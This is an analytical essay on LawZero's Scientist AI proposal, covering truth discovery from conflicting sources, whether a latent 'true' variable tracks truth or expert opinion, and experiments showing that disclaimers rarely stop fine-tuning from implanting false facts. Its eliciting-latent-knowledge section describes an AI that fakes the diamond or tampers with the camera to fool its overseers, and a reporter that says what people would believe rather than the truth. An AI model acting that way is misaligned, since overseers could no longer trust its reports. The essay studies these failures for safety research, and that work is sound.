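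Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, worked out how to detect copying between sources using only their claims. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about all five, and two of the others have copied from a third, adding some errors. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. Discounting the copied claims corrects two of these, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the last.

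The method detects copying through shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful, independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its claims. Then each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

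This works less well for yes-or-no claims such as "the compound is toxic". These have only one possible wrong answer, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 4 instead of 40. The full text of the posts may help, because shared phrasing and misspellings are much less likely to be coincidences. Copying is also hard to detect when the source is good, as Li and colleagues point out. The copied claims will mostly be true, but a system that mistakes them for independent reports will still be too confident.

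Google's system left out copy detection because nobody had made it work for billions of sources. The Scientist AI predictor would face the same problem on a similar scale, and its sources would paraphrase each other as well as copy.

### The Explainer and claims that nobody has verified

Somebody generally has to decide in advance which questions a truth-discovery system will try to answer. Google's system took its list of properties, such as nationality, from Freebase. In the Scientist AI design, any statement about the world that somebody could write down can be a latent variable, including statements about authors, such as "the laboratory's test is unreliable" or "the company believed the compound was toxic". A neural network estimates the probability of any such statement in a given context, so it can apply what it has learned about other compounds and companies.

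No computer could sum over every possible statement, so a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a small set of them for each record or question. It may also propose how they depend on each other. For the manufacturer's denial, it might propose the statements that the compound is toxic, that the company believes it is, and that the company conceals bad results. The predictor, not the Explainer, then supplies the probabilities.

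Whenever a communication act asserts X, the truth of X must be one of the choices. Bengio and colleagues call this Requirement 4.6. It addresses the worry that a predictor might rarely encounter factual syntax on topics such as history or psychology, because there are few verified facts outside mathematics and the natural sciences. The predictor could then learn to treat a factual question on those topics as another question about what people say. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that the requirement forces the network to assign a probability to the underlying claim, though not to accept the claim as true.

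The toxic compound shows how an unverified claim can still produce a training signal. Let p be the predictor's current probability that the compound is toxic. The predictor assigns the laboratory's report a probability of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is 0.26 if p is 0.2 and 0.34 if p is 0.3. Training that makes the observed report more probable will therefore tend to raise p, even though no record states as fact that the compound is toxic. The same increase in p slightly lowers the probability of the manufacturer's denial, from 0.982 to 0.978, so training on the denial pushes p down a little.

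Fitting the laboratory's report alone would push p to 1, so the training objective must also account for the prior and all the other records. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches the posterior, which would be 0.68 in the example. They do not specify a complete algorithm, so the calculation shows only what kind of signal is available.

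When the predictor answers a question, it can give a direct estimate or use the Explainer to improve it. In the second case, it samples several sets of truth values for the proposed statements, makes a prediction with each set and averages the results:

Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(y | x, zₖ)

Here x is the context, y is the statement in question, zₖ is the k-th sample of latent truth values and K is the number of samples. To predict whether the manufacturer's next statement will call the compound toxic, the system might sample a hundred possible situations. The compound would be toxic in about 68 of them, where the prediction is 0.05, and harmless in about 32, where the prediction is 0.01. The average prediction is again 0.04. Each sample takes extra computation, but users can inspect the sampled statements.

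The average can be badly wrong if the Explainer leaves out an important possibility. With the three posts, Requirement 4.6 ensures that the Explainer proposes "the compound is toxic", but it doesn't have to propose "the posters repeated the laboratory's report". If it doesn't, and the predictor treats the posts as independent, the answer will be 0.999 instead of 0.68.

Requirement 4.6 also can't ensure that the truth variable has any effect. If the predictor gives a record the same probability whether X is true or false, the record provides no evidence about X. That is correct for a denial from a company that always denies everything. But a predictor could treat all records this way, by learning who tends to say what and never using the facts to explain it. It would still assign a probability to every claim, but those probabilities would have little to do with the evidence.

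### Whether facts will do most of the explaining

Bengio and colleagues assume that this won't happen. Their Assumption 4.10, factual latent dominance, holds that once there is enough data, facts other than communication acts will typically be central to the explanations in the causal models that receive most of the posterior probability.

The argument is that people's beliefs generally result from the state of the world, and their statements from their beliefs. A model that includes the relevant facts should therefore predict statements better than one that treats each statement as an unexplained event. A single fact can also explain statements in many contexts. A compound's toxicity, for example, helps explain a laboratory report, a warning label, a lawsuit and a worried post in another language. Without that fact, a model would have to account for each separately.

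Suppose ten laboratories each report whether the same 1,000 compounds are toxic. Half of the compounds are, and each laboratory is independently right 90% of the time. Recording the 10,000 reports as unrelated yes-or-no answers takes 10,000 bits. Recording which compounds are toxic takes 1,000 bits, and recording where the laboratories were wrong takes about 4,700 more, for a total of about 5,700. A prior that favours short descriptions will therefore strongly favour a model that records the 1,000 facts separately from the laboratories' errors.

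Facts also constrain each other. A compound can't be both toxic and harmless at the same dose, and its toxicity has consequences for animal studies and hospital admissions. Communication acts don't constrain each other like this, because two authors can make contradictory claims, as Ptolemy and Copernicus did about whether the Sun orbits the Earth. Evidence about one fact can therefore bear on many others, which makes facts more useful for explaining a large and varied dataset.

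However, the saving in the example comes from the reports having a common cause, which need not be the truth of the claims. Suppose ten newspapers each decide whether to endorse 1,000 political slogans, and each follows the fashion 90% of the time. A model with one variable per slogan, for whether it is in fashion, would need the same 5,700 bits, even if all the slogans were false.

Propaganda works similarly. If a ministry tells every newspaper to report that the harvest was good, they report it because of the order, and the actual size of the harvest may have no effect on what they print. False stories can also spread without anyone planning it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, both of which spread across many web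 sources.

Assumption 4.10 could still hold in all of these cases, because it counts any property of the world other than a communication act as a fact, including people's mental states. The ministry's wish to look competent is such a fact. Bengio similarly explained that people who say the Earth is flat form a group whose false beliefs have psychological and cultural causes. This explains their agreement better than a flat Earth would, but the Earth's actual shape explains almost none of it. The assumption can therefore be true even when the truth of the particular claim X has little to do with why people assert it.

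If the predictor recognises that a claim comes from propaganda or fashion, the damage is limited, because it learns little about X from the reports and should stay close to the probability the other evidence supports. The greater danger is that it attributes the reports to the fact itself instead of their common cause, and becomes almost certain that the harvest was good. It is most likely to make this mistake where few measurements exist to contradict the reports. The proposal also relies most on latent variables in those areas, since Bengio says that communication acts are usually the only evidence about what people want, psychology, history and society.

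Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as a premise that developers should test in any working system. They suggest inspecting the statements that the Explainer samples and checking whether the predictor's answers about a fact and about people's claims are consistent across contexts. Google's system is probably the closest to a large-scale test so far. It showed that one variable for each fact and a few numbers for each source can explain much of the web. But its facts were simple, such as where somebody was born. Most people have no reason to lie about such facts, and they can often be checked against a database.

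## Whether the variable called true tracks truth or informed opinion

For much of the twentieth century, doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren presented evidence that a bacterium was responsible, and most doctors eventually agreed. A Scientist AI predictor trained only on records from before 1980 would likely give a high probability to "stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers". It could have reasonably drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence of the time, or it could have learned to treat the sentence as a statement of what doctors believe.

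Until somebody showed the predictor the new laboratory results, its answers would look the same whether the variable stood for the cause of ulcers or for medical opinion about it. The results should change the variable's probability immediately if it stands for the cause, but only when doctors change their minds if it stands for medical opinion. The formulas for inferring truth from reports work whatever the variable stands for, so something else has to make it stand for the cause of ulcers rather than medical opinion.

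### Meanings that fit the same reports

The simplest way for a truth variable to go wrong is to be upside down, as could happen with the three doctors whose agreement rates fit two opposite sets of accuracies. The same ambiguity affects any number of sources. Suppose that source s reports correctly with probability rₛ and that the sources err independently. The probability of their reports c₁ … cₘ about a claim is

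P(c₁ … cₘ) = Σₜ P(t) × P(c₁ | t, r₁) × … × P(cₘ | t, rₘ)

The sum has one term for t = 1 and one for t = 0. If we swap the labels true and false, replace every rₛ with 1 − rₛ, and exchange the two prior probabilities, the terms change places and the total stays the same.

It takes very few known answers to break the tie. Suppose a biopsy shows that a patient has the condition, and all three doctors had said so. The probability that all three would say so is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 if the doctors are usually right and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 if they are usually wrong, so this one patient shifts the odds by a factor of 84 in favour of the doctors being usually right. A predictor could still get true and false right in medicine and swap them in history, but only if it modelled authors who are reliable on one subject as systematically wrong on the other. A prior that favours simple explanations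 should make that very unlikely.

Substituting expert opinion for truth is much harder to rule out. Let e stand for what experts believe about X. Most people who write about ulcers have never looked at one under a microscope. They repeat what they learned from doctors, so once e is fixed, the real cause makes no further difference to what they write:

P(c | t, e) = P(c | e)

A predictor that uses the sentence "X" as a name for e can therefore explain their reports as well as one that uses it for t. It may even explain them better, because e is closer to the text in the causal chain. LawZero's assumption that facts will explain most of the text doesn't rule this out, because LawZero counts people's beliefs as facts about the world.

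### What verified facts can settle

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 verified facts, and experts are wrong about 1% of them. On the other 9,900, truth and expert opinion coincide, so a predictor scores the same whichever it has learned. Only the 100 expert mistakes distinguish the two. Suppose a predictor gives each of those 100 facts a probability of 0.99 if it treats "X" as meaning that X is true, and 0.01 if it treats "X" as meaning that experts believe X. Each fact favours truth by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Together, the 100 facts provide 663 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of truth by about 10²⁰⁰.

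Such records exist. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. Nobody found an exception until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Software should supply many more examples, because programmers often say their code works when running it shows that it doesn't.

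However, the figure of 6.6 bits assumes that the predictor can work out that the experts are wrong, as it could for Euler's conjecture by doing the arithmetic. If its only evidence is what experts say, even a predictor that uses "X" to mean truth should trust them and give the surprising fact a probability of about 0.01. Both meanings then score equally badly, so the record provides no bits of evidence for choosing between them.

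How developers select the facts also matters. Rob Wiblin suggested starting with things that 99.9% of people would agree on, and Yoshua Bengio accepted this for a first rough version. That would remove nearly all the useful records. Labelling mistakes could be as damaging. Suppose the labellers share half of the experts' 100 mistakes and store the experts' view as fact in those cases. Then the 50 records that favour truth are cancelled out by 50 that favour opinion equally strongly.

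Even with a perfect set of verified facts, a predictor could learn to use "X" to mean truth in fields that have such facts and expert opinion everywhere else. It would still score perfectly on all 10,000 facts. If those facts all come from mathematics, computing and the natural sciences, they don't test what "X" means for questions such as why a war started or what makes people lonely.

The evidence against the mixed meaning therefore has to come from simplicity. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the mixed meaning about a billion times less likely than "truth everywhere" if it takes 30 more bits to describe, and about a billion times more likely if it takes 30 fewer. The mixed meaning could have the shorter description, because a system that predicts what historians write already needs a good model of what historians believe, and working out what really happened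 may take additional machinery.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity arises whenever people try to extract what an AI system has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system would have to represent the tampering internally, even though the people watching would see nothing wrong.

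An obvious remedy is to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the answers for simple scenes that they fully understand. Training could produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which converts the system's own picture of the room into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in the simple scenes, so training does not favour the translator. If people mislabel any of the scenes, training favours the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

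Christiano and colleagues then try to improve the labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and afterwards record what happened. This resembles adding verified facts that experts had gotten wrong. Suppose people could think of a hundred security flaws, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who didn't think of that flaw would miss it, so a reporter that simulated this observer would do badly. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It would then fail only when a plan depended on something that no person understood.

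Giving people AI assistants to teach them more about the world leads to a similar problem, since the reporter can simulate the best-informed person the training budget can produce. Better labels require the reporter to match a better-informed opinion, but they don't guarantee that it reports the truth. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for worst cases, so their argument shows how each method could fail but gives little evidence of how often it would.

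In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of the argument. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system itself considers it the most probable answer. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either which code is correct or what the engineer would say. These give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

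Their first theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn. In that case, every model that performs optimally must simulate the evaluator. The second covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

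Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the 2025 version of Scientist AI. One of those colleagues, Ward, is also an author of LawZero's 2026 paper. The first theorem looks like a danger for any version in which language models choose the "verified" facts, because the models' mistakes are likely to follow widespread opinion and so have a pattern. The second proves only that the bad outcome is possible, and LawZero can dispute one of its conditions. The Scientist AI objective is supposed to have a single minimum, at the posterior, which depends on a prior that favours short descriptions. On this view, training does favour one outcome over others, and whether it favours truth depends on whether truth has the shorter description.

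### Anchoring the meaning of "true"

Bengio and colleagues argue that the variable tracks truth. They expect the predictor to learn what a factual statement means from everything the statement has to fit, including paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, measurements and reports by different authors at different times. They call this semantic anchoring. For example, the words "bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" name the factual variable and also appear in records of people saying so. Using one representation of those words for both should be the most compact option. A variable with a different, hidden meaning might fit some records, but it should fit the rest badly and need a longer description.

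The ulcer example suggests that some of these constraints separate truth from opinion much better than others. Translation does almost nothing, since a doctor who believes a sentence in English will also believe it in French. Contradictions help little, because experts seldom believe both a claim and its negation. Logical consequences are more useful, because experts overlook many consequences of what they believe. Measurements, where available, help most.

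Changes in informed opinion over time partly help to distinguish it from truth. A predictor trained on text from 1950 to the present can't treat the statement about stress and acid as standing for what doctors believed when each text was written, because later authors write that the earlier doctors were wrong. But the predictor could treat the statement as standing for what doctors believe now, which fits the later texts very well because their authors share that belief.

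The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* directly challenges the argument from compactness by considering cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. In those cases, a preference for short descriptions would select the simulator. The document also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of exposing simulators. A reporter could defeat this by using the system's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the observations. Each world would be coherent, so checks for contradictions might find nothing wrong either.

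In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gave another reason to think Scientist AI avoids much of the problem. The classic version assumes that a network's internal variables are unlabeled, so nobody knows where to look for a belief. Scientist AI's latent variables are sentences in ordinary language, and the predictor can interpret a new sentence from the meanings of its parts.

This makes the variables much easier to query, but it doesn't resolve the worry about the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues require a counterexample to involve a model that understands the question. The simulator meets this requirement when asked "Is the diamond in the room?" and still gives the answer a person would reach.

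Wiblin also asked whether developers could train such a system without any verified facts. Bengio said no, and explained that the facts mainly teach the predictor factual syntax. He added that for questions about psychology, it hardly matters whether some theorem is true. But facts that experts already accept fit both "this is so" and "experts believe this", so developers need facts that experts got wrong to teach the predictor which one the syntax means.

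LawZero doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Bengio and colleagues write that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network could hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements. They concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual statement has its intended meaning, and list anchoring among the premises that developers should test in a working system. They suggest checking whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, whether they respect contradictions and entailments, and whether factual questions work in fields where the training data consist mostly of communication acts.

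In a 2025 talk, Bengio similarly said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift during training. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, so he proposed tests to check that the variables' meanings match a normal language model's interpretation of them. These tests should catch large errors in meaning, but they might well miss a drift towards informed opinion, because a normal language model learns how words are used from the same people whose opinions the variables might come to track.

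### Low confidence as a safeguard

When a statement's meaning is poorly anchored, LawZero's fallback is for the predictor to give an uncertain probability or for the surrounding system to decline to answer. In the 2025 talk, Bengio described a predictor that in effect sorts statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that, with enough data and computation, its worst error would be to label a statement unknown when it had learned whether the statement was true, so people could trust its confident answers.

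In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the issue of fields without verified facts. He said a system trained on facts from the hard sciences might apply what it learned there to psychology, or it might fail completely. Bengio replied that it would fail by lacking confidence, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, and that people should want this from a system that can't determine the answer.

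This seems right if the variable called "true" tracks truth and the predictor merely lacks evidence. But if the variable tracks expert opinion, the predictor will often have plenty of evidence. The medical texts of 1970 leave little doubt about what doctors thought, so a predictor that had learned the wrong meaning of "true" would be confidently wrong about ulcers.

To be cautious in such a case, the predictor has to stay uncertain about what the statement means. Bengio and colleagues ask for this with a condition they call semantic coverage, under which the predictor may not confidently exclude a statement's intended meaning unless the data logically require it. Suppose experts almost certainly believe a claim, so the statement has a probability of 0.99 if it means that experts believe the claim, but other evidence gives it a probability of only 0.4 if it means that the claim is true. A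 predictor that gives the two meanings equal weight will answer 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.70. If it gives the opinion meaning a weight of 0.9, the answer rises to 0.93. The safeguard therefore depends on how much weight the intended meaning keeps during training, and in a field without verified facts, little besides the prior may protect that weight.

The formal guarantee of caution is that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is not. The predictor can meet this guarantee even if the statement has come to mean expert opinion, because it can match a very confident posterior about that opinion. The guarantee of accuracy rules this out only by assuming that the predictor covers the intended meaning of the statements people use.

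Bengio and colleagues also argue that the system's safety doesn't depend on getting every meaning right. When the predictor serves as a guardrail on an AI agent's actions, the kinds of harm they consider would take many coordinated errors, so an isolated misunderstanding shouldn't cause them. They expect such coordinated errors to be rare among possible predictors, because training never rewards errors for leading to harm.

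But replacing truth with expert opinion would produce related errors even if nothing in the system aimed at harm. If experts wrongly consider a compound harmless, for example, the guardrail would underestimate the risk of every action that involves it. LawZero's analysis sets aside harm from honest mistakes due to limited data, but here the data might contain warning signs that did not affect the predictions because the experts had ignored them.

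### Looking for truth inside language models

Wiblin suspected that current language models already represent truth internally because it helps them predict text, and Bengio agreed. Researchers have tested this idea by training probes on models' internal states. The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but they still illustrate the difficulty.

One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for truth without labelled examples. It presents a model with a statement and its negation, then looks for an internal score that is high for one and low for the other. The hope was that truth would be the most prominent feature to behave this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes a test in which the model had to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice to a random subset of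 the questions. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern, although the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion to get an equally clear result.

If Alice thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative, so her opinions pass the consistency test as well as the truth does. This is direct evidence that consistency under negation does little to distinguish truth from opinion. Scientist AI has an advantage over methods that rely on this test, because its training data include some known answers.

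Known answers helped a great deal in an experiment that Mallen, Brumley and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The probes were trained only on prompts without Bob, as explained in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiment on a different kind of network. In those prompts the model's answer matched the truth, so the examples did not indicate which of the two the probes should track.

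The probes mostly tracked the truth anyway. Mallen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. A separate method that detects unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

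This is encouraging for LawZero, since it shows that learning from cases where truth and opinion agree can sometimes carry over to cases where they differ. But the problem was easier than the one about ulcers. The models had the right answers available, since they gave them whenever Bob was absent. Also, only one named character was wrong, whereas before 1980 almost every medical author was wrong about ulcers in the same way.

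A model might also represent truth by recognising which kinds of author tend to tell it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors with shared features into personas, some more truthful than others, and use these to separate true statements from false ones. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and an artificial setting. If a model does this, "true" means something close to "what a reliable-sounding author would say", which works well as long as the authors who sound reliable are right.

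The more recent *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows how a truth signal can arise in a tiny, single-layer language model. Each training example contained two subject-attribute pairs, such as France's capital with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. Usually both attributes were correct, and otherwise the researchers chose both at random. A model that detected an error in the first pair could therefore lower its confidence about the second.

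In the main experiment, 99% of the examples were correct. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. A signal for whether the first pair was correct appeared abruptly in its internal state only after about 7,500 batches, in a form that a simple classifier could read. The signal appeared even though, in an idealised version of the task, knowing whether an example is correct saves only 0.08 bits per prediction when 99% of the examples are correct, compared with one bit when half are.

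Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in news articles, using labels for whether events had certainly happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were labeled certainly false, and two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. Some of these labels may come from articles reporting that several things did not happen, so this is weaker evidence that an author who makes one false claim tends to make others.

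The tiny model learned to treat as correct the attribute that appeared most often with a subject in its training data. If most examples had given Lyon as the capital of France, the signal would have marked Paris as an error. This is consistent with the warning by Sturgeon and colleagues that truth probes may measure how likely a statement is to appear in text. A predictor trained on contextualized data has more information to use, but its developers would need to check that it had learned something better than the majority view.

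Ordinary accuracy scores would be a poor way to tell whether the variable tracks truth or informed opinion. Suppose the developers withhold all verified facts from one field during training, then test the predictor on 1,000 of them, and experts are wrong about ten. A predictor that had learned expert opinion would miss all ten and still score 99%. The developers would have to score those ten separately and give the predictor enough raw evidence about each to work out that the experts were mistaken.

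## Whether trained models keep a claim apart from its label

A predictor trained on contextualized data has to learn that a web page made a claim without treating the claim as true. As of early December 2026, neither LawZero nor anyone else appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on such data. The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained ordinary language models on documents with labels such as "this story is false". Most of the labels did not stop the models from treating the documents' claims as true.

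### Ed Sheeran's Olympic gold medal

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) made up six claims, including that the pop singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook, and that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. Another was about an invented dentist, Brennan Holloway. For each claim, they generated thousands of varied documents that treated it as true, including Reddit threads arguing over whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They then added several sentences to the start and end of each document, warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

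They used these documents to fine-tune (further train) the large language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with a separate copy for each claim. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions per claim, of four types, including open-ended questions, questions that asked the model to fill in a gap, and questions that checked that it hadn't merely learned to parrot the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

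| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without labels | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents labelled false at the start and end | 88.6% |
| The labelled documents in its prompt, with no fine-tuning | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on labelled documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with the denial inside the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

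The labels reduced the effect of training on the documents by only about 4%. Belief stayed about as high when Mayne and colleagues put a denial before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could interpret the labels correctly, since it rejected most of the claims when the same documents were in its prompt.

Corrections helped more. In the Sheeran documents, the corrections named Noah Lyles, who actually won the race. Corrections were least effective for the more plausible claims.

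Only denials inside the sentence worked reliably. Mayne and colleagues tested these by writing new documents that described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% figure was for the claim that Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this when asked an open question, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a gap. The figure fell to 1.6% when the researchers removed the training signal on words related to dentistry.

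"The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" give a reader the same information, yet the first left belief that Sheeran won near 90% and the second brought it close to zero. The results therefore can't be explained by treating a denial as evidence for the claim it denies. A denial might make a sensible reader slightly more inclined to believe a claim, because people seldom deny things that nobody has suggested. If a reader thought there was a 0.1% chance that a minister had taken a bribe, and a denial was ten times as likely to appear if the minister had, the denial would raise the probability to only about 1%.

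The problem extends beyond denials. Mayne and colleagues tried four other kinds of label on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including labels that called the claim fictional or gave it a 3% probability of being true. Belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every kind. A predictor meant to output accurate probabilities should have ended up near 3% when given the 3% label. They also found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 neglected denials.

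### Disclaimers in other experiments

A year earlier, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Believe It or Not* that disclaimers had surprisingly little effect. They used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

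In one test, each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in the egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on the others. Neither a longer warning that identified the false parts nor a line announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan" worked better on the plausible claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

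The models in these studies did more than repeat phrases. In their main experiments, which had no disclaimers, Slocum and colleagues found that models used the implanted facts in practical tasks and defended most of them against an opponent over several turns. The models' internal representations of the plausible facts often resembled those of genuine knowledge. If a label doesn't stop a model from treating a claim this way, it fails at something close to what the Scientist AI proposal needs.

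In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found the same weakness in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After training on documents labelled as fictional, the model identified the relevant claims as fictional in only about 9% of its answers. It identified the Sheeran claim as fictional in 22% of its answers, with or without the labels.

### Two ways to fit the same documents

Mayne and colleagues used the claim about Vesuvius to test whether a model has to believe a claim in order to predict documents that repeat it. They fine-tuned a model on the repeatedly labelled documents and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The original model wrote these answers, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it.

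The model learned to do both. Its loss on new labelled documents, which measures how poorly it predicts each token on average, fell from 2.00 to 1.12. A model trained without the 150 questions also reached 1.12, so believing in the eruption did not help predict the documents. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief rose quickly.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that training has an inductive bias towards treating such claims as true, meaning that it tends to settle on this solution even though another fits equally well. They do not explain where the bias comes from. The finding is a problem for LawZero, because its case for the truth variable depends partly on training preferring one explanation of the data over another that fits about as well, and in this experiment training preferred the wrong one.

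Despite the bias, a network can store a claim as fictional. Penman trained small additional networks, called Goggles, to alter the adjustments that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The Goggles learned from a copy of the model whose prompt identified the fictional claims and gave the real facts. Penman then used the Goggles, without training them further, while fine-tuning models on new documents with no labels. The models identified the claims as fictional in roughly 90% of their answers, and continued training on the documents did not undo this.

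Another version taught models to treat documents as part of a safety evaluation by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked at least as well. This is a little closer to a communication act, since the model stores where a claim came from, although the attribution still implies that the claim is false. For both versions, Penman had to design training specifically to preserve the label, which ordinary training on labelled text had not done.

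### Giving the model the claim in advance

Some simpler methods also prevented belief. In a short unpublished experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and removed the training signal on that paragraph. They still trained the model to produce an entire document as its reply, but its belief in the claim did not rise.

A likely reason is that the paragraph made the document easier to predict. If the model has just read that Sheeran won the 100 metres, it can use this to predict the word "gold" a few lines later, so also storing the claim in its weights does little to improve its predictions. Without the paragraph, storing the claim is one of the easiest ways to improve them.

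The same mechanism might explain the most successful method that Slocum and colleagues tried. They trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt (background instructions) describing the false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model didn't believe the facts. Slocum and colleagues think the training probably changed how the model plays roles rather than its ordinary truthful behaviour. But the prompt also gave the model the false facts in advance, so it may have had less need to store them. An instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of a document. There, it fully prevented belief only in the egregious facts.

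Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose, to make a model believe whatever was written inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact, with no training signal on the tag itself. They tested it with facts it hadn't seen in training. The share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

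A model can learn a general rule about what a label means if it sees the label with enough different facts. In this case, the rule was to believe the contents when the tag was present. When Sutradhar and Roger left out the tag, belief stayed at the level of the untrained model, as they had hoped, but only at the lowest of the three learning rates they tried (the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model). At both higher rates, the model believed the false facts even without the tag. Giving the claim in advance may therefore reduce the pressure to store it but not eliminate it.

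### Warnings attached to bad behaviour

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether warning labels keep a model from learning bad behaviour. They generated conversations in which an AI assistant behaved badly and began each with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. After fine-tuning on these documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as a copy trained on the same conversations without warnings. The effect was strongest on questions that resembled the training conversations, and it didn't appear in every model they tested.

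LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* mentions Anthropic's finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour can make AI systems more likely to behave that way. The paper argues that contextualization removes the incentive to imitate such text by explicitly distinguishing facts from communication acts. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests that an explicit distinction in the text isn't enough for an ordinary model trained in the ordinary way. LawZero therefore needs the rest of its design, especially the training objective, to make the predictor keep facts and communication acts apart. That design also has the predictor return probabilities instead of replies, so it couldn't act out undesirable behaviour in a conversation as directly as a chatbot could.

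### Learning which sources to trust

A communication act identifies the source of a claim but usually doesn't indicate whether the claim is false, so the predictor has to decide how much to trust the source. There is some older evidence that models can learn this. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions of the aliases and questions about the people behind them. One random tag always came before correct definitions and another before wrong ones.

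The researchers then continued training on new definitions, all of them correct, with no questions. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the tag that had previously marked wrong definitions, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. The model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger in larger models.

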